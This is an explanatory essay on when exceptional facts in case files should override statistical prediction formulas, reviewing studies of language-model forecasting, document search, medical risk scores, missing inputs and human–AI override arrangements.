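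Giving a language model's answers more weight when repeated attempts agree addresses the problem of people who give a formula the same weight whether or not they know something special. But if every attempt were based on the same wrong assumption, such as that the power cuts would continue, the answers would differ little and the formula would give them too much weight.

Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence indicates how accurate its forecasts are. Tan and colleagues asked models to rate on a five-level scale how predictable each company's share price was from the news and past prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate at the levels where it was more confident, with a correlation of at least 0.97 between confidence and accuracy. The correlation compares averages for the five levels, so individual forecasts would follow the pattern much less closely. Still, someone could use such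 ratings to let a model change a formula's prediction only when the model is most confident.

### Finding the fact among other documents

In the tests so far, the forecasting model received text that someone had already selected, which no one does for a probation officer's file. In *Dr-CiK*, Tang, Williams and colleagues (2026) made models search for the facts themselves. They took forecasting tasks with useful text, many from Context is Key, spread the useful facts over several documents, and mixed these with documents that looked relevant but would lead to a worse forecast. Their 279 tasks have 25 misleading documents each and about 12 useful ones on average, all in one shared collection.

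There are five kinds of misleading document. In the professor's case, the first might report that his brother has broken a leg. The second might describe a fracture the professor had two years ago, and the third might say that he has broken a finger and cannot play the piano. The fourth might claim that he never goes to the cinema, although the sociologist's records show that he goes every week. The fifth gives true details about the professor that don't affect whether he will go tonight.

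Tang and colleagues tested five search systems. OpenAI's Codex found 50.6% of the useful documents and reported 27.9% of the useful facts. The other four reported 3.3% to 4.3% of those facts. Codex avoided 42.3% of the misleading documents, while the others avoided fewer than 30%. The systems were especially likely to cite documents that contradicted the past values, though they could have ruled these documents out by looking at the numbers.

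The table shows the scores of forecasts made from the text each system collected. Lower scores are again better. MoiraiAgent is a forecasting agent that runs on Gemini.

| Text given to the forecaster | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | MoiraiAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Original useful text | 0.253 | 0.228 |
| Text collected by Codex | 0.336 | 0.322 |
| Text collected by the other four systems | 0.566–0.649 | 0.421–0.548 |

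The original text reduced errors by 26% and 36%. Text from four of the search systems made forecasts much worse than having no text. Codex helped MoiraiAgent a little and made no clear difference to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Missing useful facts and accepting misleading ones both made the results worse. In a smaller set of tasks, Tang and colleagues removed the misleading material from what Codex had collected. This recovered about half of the improvement that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could have made with all of the useful facts. Most of the remaining loss came from facts that Codex had not reported.

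Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made worse forecasts when it received the full text of only the useful documents than when it received no text. When it received the same facts in a short statement, its error was about half of what it was without text. It could use the facts once someone had put them together, but it could not reliably combine them from several documents while also making a forecast. Search systems also found fewer of the facts when those facts were spread across a longer chain of documents.

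A broken leg might be easier to find than these facts, because one sentence is enough to report it. But other exceptions depend on a combination of facts. A file may record on page 4 that a man's only victim was his former wife, and on page 51 that she has moved abroad. Neither fact alone would do much to change a prediction of further violence.

Tang and colleagues made their test hard on purpose, and an AI system wrote the documents. Real files may contain fewer misleading passages, although the researchers think conflicting and unreliable sources could make real searches even harder. Most of the forecasters were light models, well below the best available in 2026, so the poor forecasts from MoiraiAgent and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite are weak evidence of what a leading model would do with the same documents. The results for Codex are more worrying because it was the strongest search system in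 the study and still missed most of the facts.

### Predictions from case files

Case files differ from news in ways that matter for prediction. They describe one person, often over many years. The people who write them may copy old statements into new entries or leave out what everyone in the office already knows. The outcome may also depend on what officials did after they read the file.

Vitale, Della Morte and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Cardiac Risk Management Classification using large-context Electronic Patients Health Records*, used the records of 3,482 patients at a Dutch clinic for older people to try to identify the 19% whom the hospital had marked as eligible for a programme to manage the risk of heart disease. A simple formula trained on the words in the doctors' reports produced classifications that had a correlation of 0.75 with the hospital's, where 0 is no better than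 chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o, which was given the reports in English translation and a summary of the medical guidelines but no past examples, reached 0.14.

GPT-4o found 95.7% of the eligible patients, but only because it marked about 86% of all patients as being at raised risk, a share inferred from the published figures. Just 21.6% of the patients it marked were eligible. GPT-4.1 did no better. If the clinic had made an override for every marked patient, it would have made almost four false exceptions for every true one.

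That comparison is unfair to GPT-4o in one respect. The researchers asked it whether each patient had an elevated risk of cardiovascular disease, but a patient's recorded eligibility depended on the type of appointment a nurse had entered. Vitale and colleagues themselves criticise those entries for ignoring the patient's medical history. The patients were 74 years old on average, so many of those counted as false alarms may really have been at elevated risk. The formula, by contrast, had learned from examples how the hospital assigned its codes. Both models are also old by 2026 standards, and neither was predicting a later event such as a heart attack.

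Lee and colleagues used outreach workers' case notes to predict which housing placements people would receive. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) reports that training a language model on summaries of the notes could improve both its accuracy and measures of fairness between groups. But officials decide the placements, so a model that predicts them well has learned what officials tend to do, which may not be what would help the person most.

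In an experiment on a related problem, Zhang and Coston asked 11 language models to write code that would predict risk from past records in child protection, health care and employment. A child protection hotline worker needs to know how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. But the records include children whose families were investigated and perhaps helped. If the help worked, a formula trained on all the records will treat similar children as safe, and may recommend against investigating the children who would benefit.

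One solution is to train the formula only on children whose families nobody investigated. In September 2026, the researchers tested five of the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The models often failed to use this solution or an equivalent one unless the request explained the problem. They wrote suitable code in 23% of responses on child protection, 2% on health care and 78% on employment. In 57% of the child protection responses, the model mentioned that past decisions had affected the outcomes but wrote code that ignored this effect. Ashok and colleagues found a similar gap between explaining a fact and using it, although the task was quite different.

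When given a fairly simple description of how decisions affect outcomes, these newer models wrote suitable code almost every time. So they could already account for these effects but needed a prompt to do so. Zhang and Coston still advise analysts to state what they want to predict and to check the code themselves.

Their solution also assumes that, among children with the same recorded facts, the choice to investigate had nothing to do with how they would have fared without an investigation. Private information can break this assumption, because a good team investigates a family when it has heard something alarming that the coded data leave out. The children it leaves alone are then safer than their recorded facts suggest, and a formula trained on them will underestimate the danger to the children the team investigated. A model that could also read what the team had heard might avoid some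 of this error, so free text could improve a formula even when no single sentence in it is decisive.

### People and models on the same cases

None of these studies gave people and current language models the same files, only a few of which contained a decisive fact, and counted both the real exceptions they caught and the ones they wrongly saw in ordinary files. The specialists in LEAF checked the news but made no forecasts, and the volunteers in Ashok and colleagues' study judged explanations. Ashok and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Merrill and others in which people did much better than language models at forecasting with text. But GPT-4 generated the tasks, and the models tested are now old.

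mARC-QA, a 2025 test of medical reasoning, comes closer to the broken-leg example. It takes familiar medical problems and changes one decisive detail so that the usual answer is wrong. Doctors did better than the language models of the time, including OpenAI's o1, because the models tended to give the familiar answer. Stronger models have appeared since then, so the result is evidence of a present failure only if they fail too. Expecting a trick also helps on a test made up of altered problems. In a clinic, where most patients with familiar symptoms have the familiar disease, the same suspicion would produce false exceptions.

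The earlier example of 10,000 therapy patients shows why it matters how often a system wrongly sets the formula aside. Suppose a system finds 28% of decisive facts, the share of useful facts that Codex found in its searches, and uses 75% of those it finds, the success rate of the best models on Context is Key. It would catch 21% of true exceptions, though this is only an illustration because the two figures come from different systems and tests. If 1% of patients are true exceptions, the system would correct 21 predictions. If the formula is right in 75% of ordinary cases, reversing 42 of the other 9,900 predictions, or about 0.4%, would cancel that benefit, and reversing more would do more harm than good.

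If the system found every decisive fact and still used 75% of them, it would correct 75 predictions and could make about 150 false exceptions, or 1.5% of ordinary cases, before the errors cancelled the gain. Better search would therefore help a great deal, but a model that makes an exception for one file out of 20 would still reduce accuracy.

Researchers could measure both kinds of error by mixing test cases into ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. An agency could add invented files to its caseload, some with a decisive fact and some with a fact that only looks decisive. Staff and a language model would then read all the files alongside the formula's predictions. Files with a decisive fact would have to be as rare as they are in practice.

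## Reporting an exceptional fact and deciding what follows from it

In Meehl's example, setting the formula aside takes two people. The family doctor mentions the broken leg, and the sociologist then drops the .90 probability. They can do this without the doctor knowing anything about the equation or the sociologist knowing how to diagnose a fracture.

In most settings researchers have studied, the same person reports an exceptional fact and decides what follows from it. A probation officer who learns something alarming about a man, for example, also decides whether to raise his risk level. But evidence that people are good at noticing facts does not show that they should decide what follows from them. Einhorn's pathologists gave useful ratings of the features of biopsy slides, but their overall ratings were nearly useless. A hospital could have used the feature ratings and ignored the overall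 ones.

When the exceptional fact is strong, it matters less who makes the decision. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models an organisation that can act on a prediction itself or leave the decision to someone who has private information but different aims. Leaving the decision to that person benefits the organisation only if it would make the same choices with the same information.

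Suppose an agency wants to investigate whenever a child's risk of serious harm is above 10%, but a worker who finds investigations burdensome will do so only above 30%. The formula puts one child's risk at 15%. If the worker's information can move that only to 5% or 25%, the worker will never investigate, and the agency should act on the formula. If the information usually lowers the risk to 2% but occasionally raises it to 60%, the agency and the worker would always agree, so the worker can safely decide. A broken leg is like the 60% case, because the doctor would have changed the prediction just as the sociologist did.

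For weaker facts, the agency would do better to hear what the worker knows and decide for itself. Xu's model doesn't allow this, because the worker's information stays private. In practice people can report what they know, but they may slant the report if they can tell what will follow from it. Cohen and colleagues feared that probation officers would do this with the 15 items in their formula. This is another reason to want facts that somebody else can check.

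### What files leave out

A home visitor may see that a man can barely climb his own stairs and not write it down, because the form has no place for it. A patient may tell a nurse that he has stopped taking his tablets but hide this from his doctor. A file also omits anything that happened after its last entry, such as the professor's fracture.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* offers some evidence of how much written records leave out. It compared recordings of 49 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics with the notes from those visits. In 31 visits the notes accurately reflected the issues that patients raised, and in 21 they did so for the issues that clinicians raised.

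Medical records seem to omit conversations more often than measurements. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a 2009 review, includes a study in which records showed 83% of blood-pressure measurements but only 31% of advice about smoking and 29% of counselling about alcohol. The records almost never showed smoking advice that the doctor hadn't given, so an entry was good evidence that the conversation took place. A missing entry was poor evidence that it hadn't, because if doctors gave the advice at half of all visits, about 41% of the visits with no entry would still have included it. These figures are about what doctors did, so they are only a rough guide to how often files omit facts about patients.

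*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of such a fact. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, but a common risk score for patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut does not include them. The patient's record may not mention them either, especially if the patient has seldom seen a doctor, but an emergency doctor can find out by asking.

### Treating silence as normal

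A formula needs a value for every input, so somebody has to decide what to enter when one is missing. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, tested the common practice of assuming that anything a note doesn't mention is absent or normal. The preprint covers six medical calculators, including HEART, which sorts patients with chest pain into low risk (0–3 points), moderate risk (4–6) and high risk (7 or more).

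Vera Zúñiga proposes an alternative in which a language model reads the note and labels each input as present, absent or unknown, with an exact quotation as evidence. Ordinary code then works out every score that is still possible. Suppose a patient has 2 documented points and nobody has recorded his troponin, a blood test worth 0 to 2 points. His total could be from 2 to 4, which might mean low or moderate risk, so the system requests the result. If he had 0 documented points, his risk would be low whatever the test showed, so the system would not request it.

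Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the patient's risk category. The share was 13% for HEART, a chest pain score, and 90% for PERC, a rule for excluding a blood clot in the lungs. PERC is negative only if the patient meets every criterion, so one recorded failure settles the category. Assuming that unreported findings were normal gave the correct category for 69% of the reports overall and 22% for HEART. The 52% depends partly on how accurately the model used in the study read the reports, and the share was 47% with a smaller model. Doctors write case reports for publication, so their ordinary notes may leave out more or less.

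Vera Zúñiga also ran 1,200 simulated emergency cases. Assuming that inputs missing from the notes were normal put 8.5% of the patients in too low a risk category, compared with 0.1% when the system asked about missing inputs that could change the category. The 8.5% does not estimate the rate in real hospitals, because half of the cases were chosen to have notes that didn't determine the category.

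### What an AI could find out by asking

The system asked an average of 0.92 questions per case, about half as many as a system that asked for every missing input, and both were 99.4% accurate. A version in which Claude Opus 5.5 ran the whole process did equally well when the simulated clinician always knew the answer. When the clinician sometimes didn't know or was wrong, Claude's accuracy fell to 83.5%, compared with 87.0% for the system with separate code. Claude also settled on a category too early in 2.7% of cases, which the separate code never did.

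If nobody could answer, Vera Zúñiga's fallback was to assume the highest risk still possible. That is sensible for chest pain, where overestimating the risk leads to a needless hospital admission. In a bail court, the same rule could keep a man in jail because nobody answered the phone.

Neither version would have discovered the broken leg, since both asked only about the formula's own inputs. A language model could also ask the professor's doctor an open question, such as whether anything has happened since the last entry that would keep the professor at home. This could help only if somebody has noticed the fact and is willing to share it. It is most promising for recent events and for things a visitor saw but didn't write down. Secrets are harder to learn, because a patient who confided in a nurse may not confide in a machine, and the nurse may have promised not to tell.

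Asking about rare facts in every case also produces false reports. In Vera Zúñiga's simulation, the unreliable clinician gave a wrong answer 5% of the time. If a system asked about a decisive fact in 10,000 cases, of which 100 really had it, it would get 95 true reports and 495 false ones at that error rate. It would therefore need a second check, such as asking to see the X-ray. If that check caught 95% of the false reports, only about 25 would remain.

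### How different arrangements treat exceptions

The table uses the same 10,000 therapy patients as before, of whom 100 are true exceptions, and a formula that is right in 75% of ordinary cases. The row for free override repeats the earlier example. The other rows use invented rates to show how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | True exceptions caught | False exceptions | Change in correct predictions |
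|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians override freely | 80 | 495 | −168 |
| Clinicians override only for listed, checkable facts | 40 | 10 | +35 |
| The formula uses the clinician's "exception" mark as an input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An AI flags possible exceptions and a person verifies them | 54 | 50 | +29 |

If clinicians can override the formula freely, they can act on any decisive fact they notice, including one nobody foresaw, but they can also act on every hunch.

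A list excludes most false exceptions but also misses some true ones. In the table, the list covers half of the true exceptions, and clinicians report 80% of those. Since no list is complete, an agency might let staff report an unlisted fact to someone who decides whether it meets Meehl's conditions. The facts on the list must also be nearly decisive, unlike the sex-offence convictions that led federal probation officers to raise so many risk levels.

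When the clinician's observation becomes an input to the formula, the data determine how much weight it gets. The formula was wrong for about 35% of the 575 patients whom the clinicians marked as exceptions. Its builder would therefore make the predictions for marked patients less confident but would not reverse them, because the formula was usually right. This avoids the errors that false exceptions would cause, but it also leaves the formula's errors on the true exceptions uncorrected. The mark would be more useful for the chest-pain patients, because a modest change in risk could move many of them across the 10% threshold. Entering the specific fact instead of a general mark would also help, though the builder would have to write the rule by hand if the fact were very rare.

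In the last row, the AI flags 60 of the true exceptions and 5% of the ordinary cases. A person then checks the flags and confirms 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. About nine flags in ten are false, so the result depends on how patiently she checks them. If she confirmed a quarter of the false flags instead of a tenth, the gain of 29 would become a loss of about 8.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which an algorithm picks out a few surprising facts about a case and a person decides. The algorithm can't rewrite the facts it chooses, so each is as accurate as the record. In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes, choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the error by more than half compared with always showing the same ones. It also did better than showing all 43 available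 facts, because some facts mislead more than they help. But no people took part, and the algorithm in the model has all the information that determines the best decision. A probation file doesn't show whether the man will reoffend, so an AI reading it could easily highlight the misleading facts.

### Recommendations aimed at doubtful cases

An agency can also change what the formula recommends or when it makes a recommendation. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants, who each decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew which role an applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All engineering applicants, 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants were good hires. Someone who used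 either piece of information perfectly, without the other, would have made the right decision 76% of the time.

| Recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best guess for all applicants with that personality type | 76.2% |
| Best guess for sales and communications applicants only | 81.6% |
| Best guess for all, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Best guess for sales and communications only, withheld for some types | 80.1% |

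The most successful algorithm always made a recommendation, but its designers had disregarded applicants who were engineers when choosing its recommendations. They expected participants to hire every engineer whatever the algorithm recommended, so they designed it to help with the applicants participants were unsure about. Participants departed from this algorithm more often than from the ordinary one (25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7%) but made better decisions. The gap between 81.6% and 80.1% could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that withholding advice is worse than always giving it.

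For participants, "engineer" worked like a fact on a list of permitted exceptions because it was certain and decisive. But it was not rare, since the 76% figure implies that 10 of the 25 applicants were engineers. Participants also had a chart showing which combinations of role and personality made a good hire. Even so, they made about five mistakes in 25 with the last algorithm in the table, when perfect use of the same information would have led to only one.

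Withholding recommendations is harder in broken-leg cases. A designer can withhold a formula's recommendation for a type of applicant whom people tend to judge better than the formula does. But nothing in the sociologist's data distinguishes the professor who is about to break his leg, so the designer can't arrange in advance to withhold the prediction for him. The designer can only give users a way to take the doctor's report into account.

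### Keeping score

Meehl proposed testing whether a clinician's exceptions can be trusted. The clinician records a prediction for each case and his confidence in it, and somebody later checks whether he is more accurate than the formula when he is most confident. If he is, he can override the formula in those cases and follow it in the others. An agency could do the same under any of these arrangements. It could also ask staff to record the overrides they would have made if allowed, which would show how often a stricter rule blocked a correct override.

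When both kinds of error are equally bad, clinicians break even if half of their confident overrides are right. If 60% are right, the clinic will need about 200 overrides for an 80% chance of showing that its clinicians do better than break even. If 90% are right, it will need about a dozen. A clinic can therefore confirm fairly quickly that its staff recognise real broken legs, but it may need years to confirm that their hunches are right slightly more than half the time.

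Such a scheme should give weight to a person's confidence only if confidence has been shown to predict accuracy. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a test of 15 specialists in improving websites, who tried to pick the winner in each of 50 past experiments in which a company had compared two versions of a page. They were right 48.5% of the time, and 49.3% of the time when they were highly confident. They also agreed with one another so much that their 15 opinions carried about as much information as two independent ones. These specialists were not overriding a formula, but the result casts doubt on agencies' practice of requiring a second signature on each override, because a supervisor who shares the officer's theory will tend to approve the officer's mistakes.

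Scoring is also difficult when the decision affects the outcome. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) concludes that if decision-makers simply act on their best information, the observed data can't show whether following an adviser would have turned out better. To find out, someone has to vary whose advice is followed, for example by randomly accepting or rejecting proposed overrides where either choice is defensible.

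### Testing whether doctors know something the score lacks

Alur and colleagues (2023) propose a way to test whether people's decisions contain useful information that the formula's inputs do not. The test doesn't require a record of confidence. Suppose two patients have identical inputs, but the doctor admitted one and sent the other home. Any formula that uses only those inputs must give both patients the same prediction. If the doctor had no useful information beyond those inputs, swapping the two decisions should be as likely to correct errors as to create them.

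Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or gut. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts, such as blood pressure and pulse, to rate such patients from 0 to 23. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or returned and was admitted within 30 days.

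The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. In 956 pairs, the swap did not change the number of errors, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. The swap added errors in 42 of the other pairs and removed them in only 2. If the doctors had used no information beyond these inputs, the 44 pairs should have split about evenly. When the researchers repeated the exercise with random swaps 1,000 times, the swapped decisions almost never had as few errors as the doctors' own.

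Yet the doctors did not decide more accurately than the score. They admitted 86% of patients and made the right decision for 55% of all patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 0 would have admitted 88% and been right for 53%, which is much the same. Admitting only those with scores above 7 would have been right for 79%, but would have sent home 27% of the patients who needed to stay, compared with about 1% for the doctors. Much of the doctors' apparent inaccuracy therefore came from admitting patients as a precaution.

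The test doesn't show what the doctors knew, which may have been in the patient's record but missing from the score. It also assumes that the decision did not affect the outcome, although an admitted patient can have an urgent procedure that a patient at home cannot. Alur and colleagues think this matters little here, because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because they counted patients who came back.

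The test supports using the doctors' information, but it doesn't show that doctors should make the final decision. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, looked for the best way to use that information with the same patients. They sorted the patients into seven groups within which a simple formula could not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, then used the doctor's decision to refine the prediction in each group. The average squared error fell from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.

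The doctors' information was most useful in one of the seven groups. A rule that left only that group to the doctors would have automated 86% of the decisions. It would have admitted 53.6% of the patients who could have gone home, compared with 77.0% for the doctors. But it would have admitted only 97.4% of those who needed to stay, while the doctors admitted 99.7% and the minimum in medical guidelines is 99%. The researchers also chose this rule from 2,187 possible ones by its results on the same 724 patients used to test it, so it might do less well on new patients.
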